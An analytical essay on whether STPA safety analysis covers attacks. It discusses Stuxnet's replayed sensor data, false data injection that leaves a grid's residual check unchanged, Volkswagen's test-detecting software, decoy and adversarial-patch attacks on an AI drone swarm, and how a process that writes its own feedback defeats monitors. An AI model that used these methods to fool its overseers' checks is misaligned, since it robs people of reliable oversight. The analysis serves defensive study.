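Leveson demonstrates this with the automatic aircraft brakes. The unsafe control action is that the brake controller does not brake during the landing roll. Several of the adversary's methods closely match the accidental causes, as the table shows. (A denial-of-service attack floods a channel with traffic so that real messages get through late or not at all.)

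| Fault in the loop | Accidental cause | Adversary's version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback shows too little wheel speed | The wheels hydroplane on a wet runway | He spoofs the wheel-speed signal |
| Wheel speed arrives late | A filter delays the signal | He mounts a denial-of-service attack |
| No wheel speed arrives | The sensors fail | He cuts their power, or blocks the signal |
| The brake command has no effect | An earlier command put the brakes in another mode | He injects a command that does the same |

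An analyst who had carefully listed the accidents would already have the outline of the attacks, which is good evidence for Leveson's view that the same analysis can cover both.

The remedies for deliberate and accidental causes match less well. Authenticating the wheel-speed signal would stop the spoofer but would not help on a wet runway. A faster filter would fix the ordinary delay but not the denial-of-service attack. A remedy for most of the cases in the table has to work without the signal, and the aircraft already has one, because the crew can command the hydraulic brakes directly. The claim about remedies therefore holds for measures that work even when the controller's belief is false, but it is much weaker for measures that try to keep the belief true.

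### Stuxnet as Leveson tells it

Leveson uses Stuxnet in both versions of the argument. Stuxnet was malicious software that became publicly known in 2010. It targeted the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it.

On Leveson's account, the loss was damage to the centrifuges, and the constraint was that they must never spin above a maximum rate. The unsafe control action was a command to increase speed when they were already at the maximum. The controller gave it because its process model showed a lower speed than the true one. An operator's slip or a software bug might have caused that error, but here an attacker did. Leveson says the most effective safeguards are the same in all these cases, and suggests a mechanical limiter on rotor speed or an analogue speed gauge.

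The limiter is about the best example she could have chosen. Like the outlet whose circuit runs through its own cover, it needs no information, so false data from a bug or a spy cannot affect it. The gauge is a weaker safeguard because, although its reading does not pass through the software, someone still has to look at it, believe it over the computer screen, and act.

### What the technical reports describe

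Analyses of Stuxnet by the security company Symantec give a different account of the commands. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's final goal as changing the code on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run valves and motors, so that the equipment would work as the attackers intended. Stuxnet would also hide the changes from the operators. A Symantec post adds that Stuxnet waited until the motor drives had run at very high frequencies for some time, then hijacked the controller's code and began to alter how the drives behaved.

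So the speed commands came from the attackers' code. No legitimate controller asked for more speed because it thought the centrifuges were slow.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, found two separate attacks in the malware (*To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013). The older one did not involve the centrifuges' speed. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke down constantly, so the plant had a protection system to keep production going. Each centrifuge had three fast valves that isolated it when it began to vibrate, so that engineers could replace it. If too many centrifuges in one group were isolated, the gas pressure in the group rose, endangering the rotors, and another valve released the excess gas.

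The older attack turned this protection system against the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis of the early version by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that it worked by closing valves. According to Langner, the malicious code disconnected the plant's control logic from its electrical inputs and outputs, and let that logic run normally only while no attack was in progress. Before attacking, the code recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings, and during the attack it replayed them in a loop. The control room screens showed normal operation, and the software alarms received the same recording.

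Leveson is referring to the later, simpler attack. It was meant to spin the rotors too fast and to take them through their critical speeds, at which a rotor resonates and can shake itself apart.

A mechanical limiter would have blocked the overspeeding, but not the pressure attack or the resonance, since a rotor also passes through critical speeds below its maximum. Langner explains that the stress on a rotor wall depends on both speed and gas pressure. An STPA analyst who had named "too much stress on the rotor" as the hazard would have considered both, and would have wanted a mechanical pressure relief as well as the limiter. This gap is a fault in the worked example, and STPA itself can handle it. But the protection system is harder to reconcile with the claim that the same measures stop accidents and attacks, because it was Iran's fairly ingenious remedy for accidental breakdowns, and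 the attackers used it to carry out the pressure attack.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Langner notes that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors saw at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

Nourian and Madnick (2014), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, apply the systems-theoretic approach to Stuxnet. They argue that the vulnerabilities it exploited could have been dealt with at the design stage, and conclude that the approach can identify such threats and give designers practical recommendations. *Security Weaknesses in Cyber Physical Systems (CPS)*, a summary from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan at the same university, makes the related point that analysts who study the failure of single components miss threats to the interactions between them. This fits Stuxnet, since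 the valves and drives did as their controllers told them. Still, Nourian and Madnick worked four years after Stuxnet was discovered and knew what they were looking for, so a design team in 2005 would have had a harder time.

### Whose process model was false

In Leveson's version, the controller with the false belief also gives the unsafe command, whereas in the technical reports these are different parties.

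The attackers' code gave the command, and its process model was accurate. The code needed an accurate model because it monitored the process and attacked only when a very specific combination of conditions came up. During the pressure attack, replayed readings gave the plant's own control logic a false process model, but this did no harm because the logic's commands no longer reached the valves.

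The damage happened because the operators saw a healthy plant on their screens, believed it, and left the plant running. Their unsafe control action was not giving the shutdown command. Their rule of not stopping a plant that is working properly was a good one. The replay gave them grounds for the decision the attackers wanted, and they made it freely, so this half of Stuxnet looks a lot like reflexive control.

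The engineers one level up had to explain the broken machines. Langner points out that broken centrifuges were common at Natanz. The monitoring screen showed each centrifuge that the valves had cut off as a grey dot, and grey dots are visible even in official press photographs of a presidential visit. An engineer with years of experience of bad rotors would naturally blame another breakage on a bad rotor. On one reading, the attackers cared more about this belief than about the centrifuges. Iran had thousands of spares, and after an openly destructive attack it would have investigated, secured the remaining machines and probably returned to full production within months. Engineers who kept looking for faults in their own equipment would lose much more time.

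If that reading is correct, intent did matter at Natanz, because the engineers needed to know that someone was sabotaging the process and their process model did not include that fact. Replacing the rotor is the right response to an accident but useless against sabotage. Leveson's argument concerns what the analyst needs to know about intent and hardly addresses what the controller needs to know.

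STAMP can model the corrected account. An analyst would add the malware to the diagram as a controller that nobody at the plant had included, and would mark the operators' feedback as false. Leveson's brake example already includes an adversary who injects commands.

A third party, not the centrifuges, carried out the deception. The readings were accurate when they left the sensors, but the malware sat between the sensors and everyone who relied on them. A gauge connected directly to the rotor would have helped because it would have bypassed the channel the attackers had corrupted. It would not offer that safeguard if the process chose its own readings.

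### Critics who want a model of the attacker

Several writers on security accept STAMP's control loops but think the method doesn't help analysts where they need it. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, say that STPA helps analysts find scenarios in which a control loop fails but gives no guidance for finding intentional ones. They say that even STPA-Sec does not distinguish intentional scenarios, though these are central to security analysis.

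They propose adding attack-defence trees. The root is the attacker's goal, and the branches break it into smaller steps, with countermeasures attached where the defender has one. In their version, the top of the tree contains only the attacker's intentions. Each intention branches into ways of tampering with the control loop's controller, actuator, process and sensor, and the lowest branches are concrete weaknesses in components. They attach a profile of the attacker's skill and motive to each tree, ranging from an amateur with borrowed tools to an elite hacker, so the analyst can drop attacks beyond that person's abilities.

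Their case is a 2014 attack on a German steel mill. The attackers got in through a phishing email, moved to the production network and disabled the furnace's safety settings, and the staff could not shut the furnace down. In the STPA part of their analysis, they identify unsafe control actions such as closing the water pump while the hot air is still on. A tired programmer could cause every one of these by mistake, which illustrates Leveson's point that intent does not matter. The phishing email is harder to find with STPA, because nothing in the furnace's control loop suggests it.

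In *A General Framework for Characterizing and Evaluating Attacker Models*, Deloglos (2021) criticizes structured review processes more broadly, and he counts STPA-Sec among them. He says that in most of them the attacker's perspective is ad hoc and often lacks structure, so its quality depends on which experts take part. He also cites security specialists who advise against telling people to "think like an attacker". This partly supports Leveson, who doesn't want analysts guessing at motives either, but he proposes a better model of the attacker, while she postpones the question of motive.

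Howard's doctoral thesis, *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (2019), goes furthest and changes the underlying model as well. STAMP borrows the human-factors researcher Jens Rasmussen's idea that systems drift towards a boundary of safe operation as people save money or effort. Howard's STAAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident & Attack Model and Processes) adds a second boundary, for security. Some changes move a system towards one boundary and away from the other, while others, such as letting only trained staff log in to a machine, keep it clear of both. Well-meaning people who reuse passwords bring the system near the security boundary, and an attacker then pushes it over. The model sensibly treats an attack as a mixture of malice and ordinary carelessness, which avoids separating attacks too sharply from accidents.

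The method built on STAAMP is SE-STPA (Security-Enhanced STPA). After identifying the unsafe control actions, the analyst lists possible adversaries and records each one's resources and intent. Howard considered a fraudulent customer and an insider for a smart electricity meter, and states, activists, curious individuals and unintentional adversaries for a fleet of drones. The analyst marks points where someone could interfere with the control structure, assigns each adversary as many of these points as its abilities justify, and writes requirements to block the resulting sequences of actions. A formal model then helps to check that the requirements do not contradict one another.

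Howard first tried something close to what Leveson recommends. An earlier version of his method left the security analysis to the causal-scenario step, and he reports limited success. The step became too complicated because the analyst had to look for leftover safety problems and almost every security problem at once. A companion paper, *A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B*, adds that safety dominated the analysis and that security problems without a safety effect did not come up easily. One of its examples is an attacker who reads a controller's process model, which may cause no hazard at the time but helps him prepare. For reflexive control, this may be the most valuable information he can steal, since an initiator who knows what the controller believes can tell how much he has to change.

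One developer's experience with one method is weak evidence. SE-STPA also depends on experts, a problem Howard finds in STPA, because somebody still has to think of the adversaries.

### The worst-case reply

STAMP's reply to these critics is its definition of a hazard, which already assumes a worst-case environment. An attacker can't make the environment worse than that, so analysts don't need to estimate his skill or motives, only to keep the system out of the state he could exploit.

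The reply works well for the early steps. Too much stress on a rotor is dangerous whoever causes it, and a team can record that hazard without knowing whether any government is interested in its centrifuges. The reply also answers part of the complaint about secrets, because the analysis will cover the loss of sensitive information if stakeholders list it among their losses.

It works less well at the last step, because the definition concerns conditions outside the system and false feedback occurs inside it. If analysts extended the worst case to feedback and assumed that any signal might be false at the worst moment, almost no controller that relies on feedback would pass. The brake unit would fail, and so would the crew if they relied on their instruments. In practice analysts have to decide which channels to trust, and this depends on who could get at the wiring, the software supplier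 or the maintenance laptop. Leveson's extra question in STPA-Sec brings in these questions about an adversary but gives no method for answering them.

Procter and colleagues, whose SAFE and Secure method Howard reviews in his thesis, accept the view that it makes no difference whether an input is wrong by accident or by manipulation. Their method shows how this view can mislead a designer. One protection it allows is a check that each input lies within acceptable values. Such a check would catch many faulty sensors, but Stuxnet's 21 seconds of recorded readings would have passed, because they were acceptable values from a few minutes earlier.

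### The Carnegie Mellon wargame

Experiments can partly answer whether STPA-Sec helps defenders foresee attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a set of slides by Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (Carnegie Mellon University, March 2026), reports a small test. The slides start from Leveson's premise that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws.

The system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One human operator supervised it through an AI agent, while a computer vision model looked for intruders. The defending team, Blue, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The attacking team, Red, used a modified form of STPA-Sec. Red did not know how Blue had built the system, so it worked out which functions any such system would need, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth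 reporting, and looked for unsafe control actions in them.

The two teams named the same four losses, but Blue put loss of life first and Red put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards were also mostly the same, although only Red thought of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Blue's design contained every function that Red had deduced. This quite strongly supports Leveson's claim that a team can identify the dangerous states without knowing who the attacker is or, in Red's case, without having seen the system.

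Red then produced 21 attacks. Twenty (95%) were relevant to Blue's system, 11 (52%) were ones Blue had not anticipated, and 10 (48%) were at least partly successful.

Three of the attacks involved the same unsafe control action, in which the drone gives no alert although an unidentified person is present. In one, Red disguised its soldiers as Blue's, but this failed because Blue's own people carried machine-readable tags. In another, the intruders wore patches with a printed pattern that makes a vision model overlook them. Blue had considered training the model against such patches and processing its input, and Walsh and colleagues left the outcome open until someone tests it in practice. The third attack succeeded. The drone automatically investigates any ambiguous signature, so Red created such signatures to draw it off its planned route and away from the real intruders, and Blue had no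 protection against this.

Nothing in the drone's process model need be false here. The signature is ambiguous, and going to look is a reasonable rule. The case has the same structure as the two bridges, with the drone in place of the commander's reserve. A safety analyst with no interest in enemies could have found the flaw by imagining a deer at the edge of the camera's range. A deer will rarely appear just as somebody is climbing the fence, but Red could arrange that timing.

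Blue anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks with a method that leaves the adversary until last, and Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and develop protections. But Blue missed the other 11, which were found by a team whose job was to pursue an attacker's goals. Both teams used the same family of methods, so the difference between them lies largely in that job and in the people who did it.

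It was a single exercise with one system and no comparison team using attack trees, SE-STPA or plain intuition, so it is impossible to say whether missing 11 of 21 is bad. Walsh and colleagues do not give the size of the teams. The outcomes also seem to come from checking each attack against Blue's list of protections, without flying any drones, and an attack that succeeds on paper could fail at a real fence. For example, a second drone might cover the gap the first one left. Red seems to have considered that, since another attack on its list triggers an investigation by two drones at once.

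## What changes when the process chooses its own feedback

A gauge wired directly to a rotor would have bypassed the malware at Natanz. A more direct view of the game wouldn't help the card player's opponent, who already sees every hand. The hands mislead him because the other player decided which ones to lose.

The card player produces shaped feedback, which is feedback whose content depends on how the controller will read it. The test is whether the signal would have been different if the controller had interpreted it by another rule while the true state of the process stayed the same. The card player's feedback meets this test because he wouldn't lose early hands on purpose if he knew his opponent took early losses for a trick. A hot lamp causes ordinary sensor error in a thermostat because it warms the sensor by the same amount however the thermostat interprets the reading.

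The test has to hold the true state fixed because a controller's decisions affect later feedback in every control loop. When a thermostat switches on the heater, its reading soon rises, but only because the room is warmer.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish shaped feedback from sensor error, since every item of shaped feedback can be true and sensor error can be large and systematic. A strategic process chooses its feedback by predicting what its controller will infer, so the feedback it produces is always shaped. Feedback can also become shaped without such prediction.

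### Two reports of "safe"

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a controller initially puts the probability that its process is unsafe at 10%. It has two sensors, each with a 5% miss rate (reporting an unsafe process as safe) and a 5% false alarm rate, and both report "safe".

If the sensors err independently, an unsafe process gets two such reports with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and a safe process gets them with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance that the process is unsafe is then

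(0.1 × 0.0025) / (0.1 × 0.0025 + 0.9 × 0.9025) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that an unsafe process can write one or both of the reports, and always writes "safe". A safe process leaves its sensors alone.

| Who determines the reports | Two "safe" reports if unsafe | Two "safe" reports if safe | Chance that the process is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent sensors | 0.25% | 90.25% | 0.03% |
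| An unsafe process writes one | 5% | 90.25% | 0.6% |
| An unsafe process writes both | 100% | 90.25% | 11% |

The last figure is higher than the controller's initial 10% because a safe process sometimes sets off a false alarm and this unsafe one never does. A clean record is therefore slight evidence that the process is unsafe. If the unsafe process set off alarms at the same rate as a safe one, the controller's estimate would stay at exactly 10%.

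The sensors would show 5% error rates in a bench test in all three rows, but in the last row those rates no longer describe the reports that an unsafe process sends. A controller that assumes independence when the process writes both reports underestimates the danger by a factor of about 350.

Controllers seldom know which row they are in. If a controller allows a 1% chance that an unsafe process writes all the reports, two "safe" reports bring the probability of danger down to about 0.15%, five times the figure for independent sensors. A third brings it to 0.13%. After that it starts to rise, because unbroken agreement is more likely when the process writes the reports than when real sensors do. If the controller knows the sensors are independent, every further "safe" report divides the odds of danger by 19. A small doubt about who writes the reports therefore limits how confident the controller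 can become, however many it receives.

### What the controller can no longer rely on

Engineers fit redundant sensors because chance rarely breaks two sensors in the same way at the same time. Damodaran and Rowe (2019), in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that this reasoning doesn't carry over to attacks. Several natural faults together are less likely than one, but a single attack can have several effects, and the attacker controls which effects occur and where. When the process controls every sensor's reports, ten sensors are worth no more than one. A sensor the process can't influence is still worth having, since it accounts for the whole difference between 11% and 0.6% in the table.

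The absence of alarms also stops being evidence of safety. It is evidence only if an unsafe process would probably have set off an alarm, and a process that writes its own reports can stay silent whether or not it is safe. Similarly, engineers can estimate a failure rate from a long clean record only if future operation resembles past operation. A process that behaves well until some condition is met can build up a clean record of any length before then.

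A process that chooses its own feedback and knows the controller's threshold also places its errors where they change the decision, so it needs only small, rare errors to mislead the controller. For example, a pressure vessel with a limit of 100 bar might have a gauge that is typically off by 2 bar, but these errors rarely matter because the pressure is usually around 80. A second vessel with the same limit chooses its own readings. They are exact on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day the pressure is 105 and the gauge shows 99. The average error is 0.06 bar, so someone comparing the gauges by average accuracy would pick the second, even though it is wrong on every day when the operator needs to act.

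Finally, the process adapts to each fix. If the operator of the second vessel lowers the alarm to 98 bar, the gauge will show 97 on the bad days. The operator may well have tested the new setting against old records and correctly found that it would have caught every past false reading, but that is weak evidence that it will catch the next one.

### True reports that mislead

A process that can't falsify its reports may still be able to choose which ones to send. Suppose an inspector asks a plant for a certificate from a passed safety test with the same 5% error rates as before. The plant can repeat the test and send only the pass. An unsafe plant that tries up to twenty times has a 64% chance of getting a pass. Its certificate is genuine, but an inspector who knew about the repeats would lower his estimate of the chance that the plant is unsafe only from 10% to about 6.7%. A certificate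 from a single test would have lowered it to about 0.6%.

The Monty Hall puzzle has the same structure. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host knows where the prize is and always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that has no prize. He opens door 3 and shows a goat. Door 2 is now twice as likely as door 1 to hide the prize, although the two may seem equally likely. If the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, whereas if it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 instead, and we assume he chose between them at random.

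The host has not lied, but the contestant goes wrong by treating "there is a goat behind door 3" as a fact that turned up by itself and ignoring the rule that produced it. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, call such a rule a protocol and explain that ordinary updating gives the right answer once the protocol is included. The protocol can safely be left out under a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random", which requires, roughly, that a report be equally likely under every state it is compatible with. Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition does not often hold.

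Taking a report at face value can lead to error even when the reporter isn't trying to mislead. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), which proposes update rules for such cases, gives an example in which a reporter sees a number from 1 to 6 and says either "it is in 1 to 4" or "it is in 3 to 6". If the number is 3 or 4, both reports are true and he tosses a coin to choose. With a fair die, someone who hears "1 to 4" and takes it at face value will put the chance of a 3 or 4 at one half. The correct chance is one third, because a 3 or 4 would have led to the other report half of the time. No rule for choosing when both reports are true would make both safe to take at face value.

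This matters for STPA because the plant's certificates are accurate, so an analyst who asks only whether the feedback is accurate would find no problem. The closest entry on the handbook's list is correct feedback that the controller misinterprets, but the inspector's interpretation would have been right if the plant had tested only once. He doesn't know how the plant selects what it sends. Reflexive control can work entirely in this way, since its definitions never required false information.

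### Readings that agree with one another

A controller can check readings against each other instead of relying on any single one, as power grid control centres routinely do. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed how an attacker can get past this check in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

The centre wants to know the grid's state, a list of numbers *x* that usually gives the voltage angles at the points where lines meet. It has only meter readings *z*, which are related to the state by

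*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The matrix *H* describes how each meter should respond to each state variable, and *e* is meter error. There are normally more meters than state variables, so the centre calculates the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those it would expect if the estimate were right. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some reading is bad.

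Now let the attacker pick any list of errors *c* and add *a* = *Hc* to the readings. The best-fitting estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed the check, the altered ones pass too, and the estimate is wrong by exactly the amount the attacker chose.

In a toy version, the state is a set of flows. Two lines feed a junction and a third carries the total away. The true flows are 30 and 20, so the meters read 30, 20 and 50. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 40, the numbers no longer add up. The best-fitting flows are then 36.7, 16.7 and 53.3. Each differs from its meter reading by 3.3, which may trip the alarm. If he raises the first and third readings by 10 each, they become 40, 20 and 60, which add up. To do this, he needs to know only how the meters relate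 to one another, not the true flows.

Extra meters do make the attacker's work harder. Liu and colleagues prove that with *m* meters and *n* state variables, anyone who can alter more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct such an attack. In the toy grid, any two of the three meters are enough. Each extra meter raises this number by one, a much smaller gain than dividing the odds by 19. The attacker often needs far fewer. In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, putting a chosen error into one chosen variable took about ten meters in most cases.

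The result assumes that the attacker knows *H*, which normally only the control centre has and which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. He must also be able to alter enough meters, many of them in guarded substations. The result further assumes a linear model, an approximation that gets worse for large grids, and original readings that passed the check. Experienced operators might also notice something odd that the check misses. Liu and colleagues say that real-world constraints strictly limit these attacks, and that they "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

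Their attacker is an outsider who has to break into the meters. A process that generates its own readings already has that access, but it still needs something like *H*, knowledge of how its controller compares one report with another. In any system, linear or not, a consistency check can reject only readings that no possible state of the process would produce, so readings that describe a possible state other than the actual one will pass.

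Damodaran and Rowe reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They formalise Leveson's idea of a process model that doesn't match the process by comparing the states and transitions in the controller's model with those the real process can reach. If the model leaves something out, the controller will either fail to observe some change of state correctly or correctly observe a change that its model says can't happen. Only the second gives it a chance of noticing an attack. But a mismatch can also arise when the model is complete and correct. In their example, a lift goes down one floor while a tampered signal tells its controller that it went up one. The model correctly allows both movements, so it needs no correction. Damodaran and Rowe conclude that improving the model may not be enough and that the system as a whole needs fixing.

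### Where misleading reports come from

Misleading reports have at least four sources: chance, selection, design and reasoning. People intend to mislead in some of these cases, but intent is a poor predictor of which safeguards will fail.

**Chance.** On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, one of the three units that supply flight data had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. The flight computers compared the three units' figures for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If a figure they were using strayed from the others, they relied on a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well except when one unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the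 12 crew were injured.

The spikes got through the one gap in the check, but the faulty unit would have sent the same values if the flight computers had used a different algorithm. The gap caused a pitch-down only after more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, whereas someone who knew the algorithm and could write the data could have used it on any flight. One repair was enough because the faulty unit couldn't adapt to a new algorithm. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the ATSB reasonably wrote that people could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again.

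Suppose a rice farmer pulls up every plant that doesn't look like rice. The weeds vary, and those that look most like rice survive to set seed, so after enough seasons the remaining weeds look very much like rice. If he had judged plants only by leaf colour, he would eventually have got weeds with rice-coloured leaves. Selection therefore shapes the weeds' appearance according to how he identifies rice, even though the weeds have no model of him.

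The same can happen in software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, describes evolution exposing hidden bugs and finding solutions that the investigators had not considered or had thought impossible. Evolution can also find flaws in a safety test. If 100 of 1,000 evolved programs are unsafe, a test with the earlier error rates passes 5 of them, along with 855 safe ones. A second run will probably catch all 5 if they passed by luck, but if they passed because of some lasting feature that the test overlooks, they will pass again. The share of unsafe programs after two tests is then 5 in about 817, or 0.6%, the same as for a process that writes one of its two reports. If the researcher then breeds the next generation from the survivors, more of the unsafe programs will have the feature and the test's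 miss rate will rise.

Damodaran and Rowe describe thieves who fit a cash machine with a device that traps banknotes on their way out. The customer gives up and leaves, and the thieves come back for the money. The machine records the cash as taken because it can't distinguish a trap from a customer's hand. The trap predicts nothing, but its designer chose its form so that the machine would make this mistake. Damodaran and Rowe suggest a timer that detects when cash has been in the tray too long. Existing traps can't respond to a timer, so it would work until a thief built a trap that empties the tray.

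In 1944 Germany began bombarding London with flying bombs, and later with rockets. The launch crews couldn't see where these fell, so they corrected their aim partly from the reports of agents in Britain, who were secretly working for MI5. Most of the flying bombs were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. British officers had the agents exaggerate the number falling in the north and west and say as little as possible about the south and east, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range further.

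The officers needed a subtler method for the rockets, because the Germans could calculate when each one had landed. The agents reported real hits in central London but gave them the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short, so only the pairing of place and time was false. Over four weeks in early 1945, the true average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week. The officers credited the deception, although the drift alone doesn't prove them right.

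The officers' choice of reports depended closely on what the Germans inferred. They watched what questions the Germans asked and what they paid, to judge how far the Germans trusted each agent. One man in the Iberian peninsula, whom the officers didn't control, was selling the Germans invented reports, so the officers plotted the bombs he reported on a map and sent just enough reports of their own to bring the combined average to where they wanted it. A party that writes only some of the reports can therefore do better than the 0.6% row suggests, if it knows the other reports and how the controller combines them. Independent news still limited what the officers could report. If a bomb had hit St Paul's Cathedral, no agent could have reported that it hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon have reached Germany.

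### How much of the claim about intent survives

These cases suggest that safety depends on whether the controller's inference affects the feedback it receives. The weeds intend nothing, yet a second weeding by the same rule fails against them. A vandal who throws stones at a plant's sensors does intend harm, but he doesn't know or care how the controller reads them, so extra sensors work about as well against him as against hail.

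Intent does affect how quickly the feedback changes, at least when a capable reasoner has it. Weeds have to survive a new method of weeding before they can adapt to it, so a new test catches them at its full rate the first time. Traps don't change until the thief returns to his workshop. If MI5's officers had learned of or guessed a new German rule, they could have changed their reports before the Germans acted on it. A controller facing a reasoner therefore can't count on even one surprise. A process that picks its reports for the effect they will have is hard to describe without a word much like "intend", so for this source the distinction between intent and dependence nearly disappears.

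Leveson's claim that intent only adds causal scenarios is partly right. It holds for finding hazards and unsafe control actions, and for safeguards that use no feedback, such as the mechanical limiter. The weeds also support her claim, since they show that a process with no malicious intent can cause the same trouble as a malicious one.

The claim fails where it treats a planted belief as one more item on the list of causes. Engineers respond to a scenario about wrong feedback with a second sensor, a tighter filter or a consistency check, and much of the value of these remedies comes from the errors being independent of the controller's reading. So the calculations about the two sensors matter even though STPA doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios. An analyst can check for this independence by asking, for every upward arrow in the control structure, whether the message would be different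 if the process were in the same state but the controller read the message differently. A wheel-speed signal on a wet runway wouldn't change, so a second sensor that works on a different principle is a good remedy. But if the signal comes from someone who has studied the brake software, it would change, and a second sensor is worth adding only if that person can't write its reports too.

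## Whether a control diagram can show a process that models its controller

To answer that question about an upward arrow, an analyst has to know whether the sender of the message has a model of its reader. STAMP gives every controller a process model, which normally describes what is below the controller in the diagram, but a strategic process needs a model of what is above it. If the diagram has no place for such a model, analysts who look for causal scenarios by working around the diagram may never ask about it.

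### Nested models that STAMP already contains

A control diagram can show a process that models its controller. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a proposal for analysing the hazards of AI systems, includes other controllers among the things a controller may control. An analyst can therefore draw a process model and a control algorithm inside any controlled process that makes decisions. That process model can include the superior controller, because a subordinate interacts with its superior and, according to *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), a process model covers the state and behaviour of the elements a controller interacts with.

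STAMP even allows one controller to model another controller's process model. Leveson points out that a person who supervises an automated controller needs a process model of the automation as well as one of the physical process, and that analysts have to ask how each could become inaccurate. She also wants the supervisor to have direct input from the sensors, so that he can notice when the automation's process model is wrong. To notice that, he has to compare the state the automation has recorded with the real one.

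In the Tupolev accident in Moscow, the pilots correctly modeled the aircraft as having landed, but the extra model, their model of the software's model, was wrong. They expected the thrust reversers to deploy, so in effect they believed that the software had registered the landing too.

Nested models are therefore not new to STAMP. But in Moscow the party with authority held the nested model, and the software below had no model of the pilots. When the controlled process is strategic, the lower party holds the nested model and uses it to choose its feedback. Analysts don't usually draw that model. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), for example, lists the environment, the automated controller and the controlled process as the typical contents of a human controller's mental models, but not whoever supervises the human.

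### The Volkswagen emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 diesel cars of model years 2009 to 2016 whose software detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, or up to nine times for the models with larger engines.

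The software used steering wheel position, vehicle speed, engine running time and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". This was possible because a laboratory test follows a published drive cycle, a fixed pattern of speeds driven on rollers.

The people behind the software also supplied information to regulators. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) gives the fullest short account, summarising the charging documents and a statement of facts. The company had agreed to plead guilty, but the charges against individual employees were still accusations. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that certain Volkswagens emitted far more on the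 road than on the rollers. For over 18 months afterwards, employees gave regulators test results, data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems.

### The plain loop

The simplest drawing has two boxes, with EPA as the controller and Volkswagen with its cars as the controlled process. EPA's control action is certification, without which the company can't sell the cars. Test results come back as feedback. EPA's process model contains the false entry "these cars meet the limit on the road".

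STPA handles this drawing well. The unsafe control action is that EPA certifies cars that exceed the limit on the road. The analyst then asks why EPA believed the cars complied. The laboratory results were accurate measurements of what the cars did there, so either EPA misread them as evidence about the road, or the loop had no feedback from the road. Both answers lead to road testing, which an analyst could have recommended in 2008 without thinking about fraud. Road tests with portable equipment later revealed the discrepancy, and the civil settlement required Volkswagen to test cars in use with the same type of equipment.

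However, the diagram would look the same if Volkswagen had been honest and its emissions controls had worked less well at motorway speeds that the test didn't include. EPA's process model would be false in the same way, and the analyst could reasonably suggest a more realistic drive cycle instead of testing on the road. That would close the gap in the honest case, but Volkswagen's engineers would probably have programmed their software to recognise the new cycle once it was published. The plain loop doesn't show which situation the regulator is in, because it doesn't show why the laboratory and road results differ.

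### A controller inside the process

A fuller diagram expands the Volkswagen box into a hierarchy, with company staff at the top, the engine software in the middle, and the emissions hardware at the bottom. The software is an ordinary controller. Its process model has an entry for whether a test is in progress, and the software updates this entry using the steering wheel and other inputs. Its control algorithm runs the hardware fully if the entry is "yes" and cuts it back if the entry is "no".

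This explains why repeated laboratory tests agreed with one another. EPA designed the test procedure as part of its control over carmakers, but the procedure was also the software's source of information about EPA. The feedback shown by the upward arrow therefore depended on a procedure that came down from the controller, and repeating the same procedure could not have removed that dependence.

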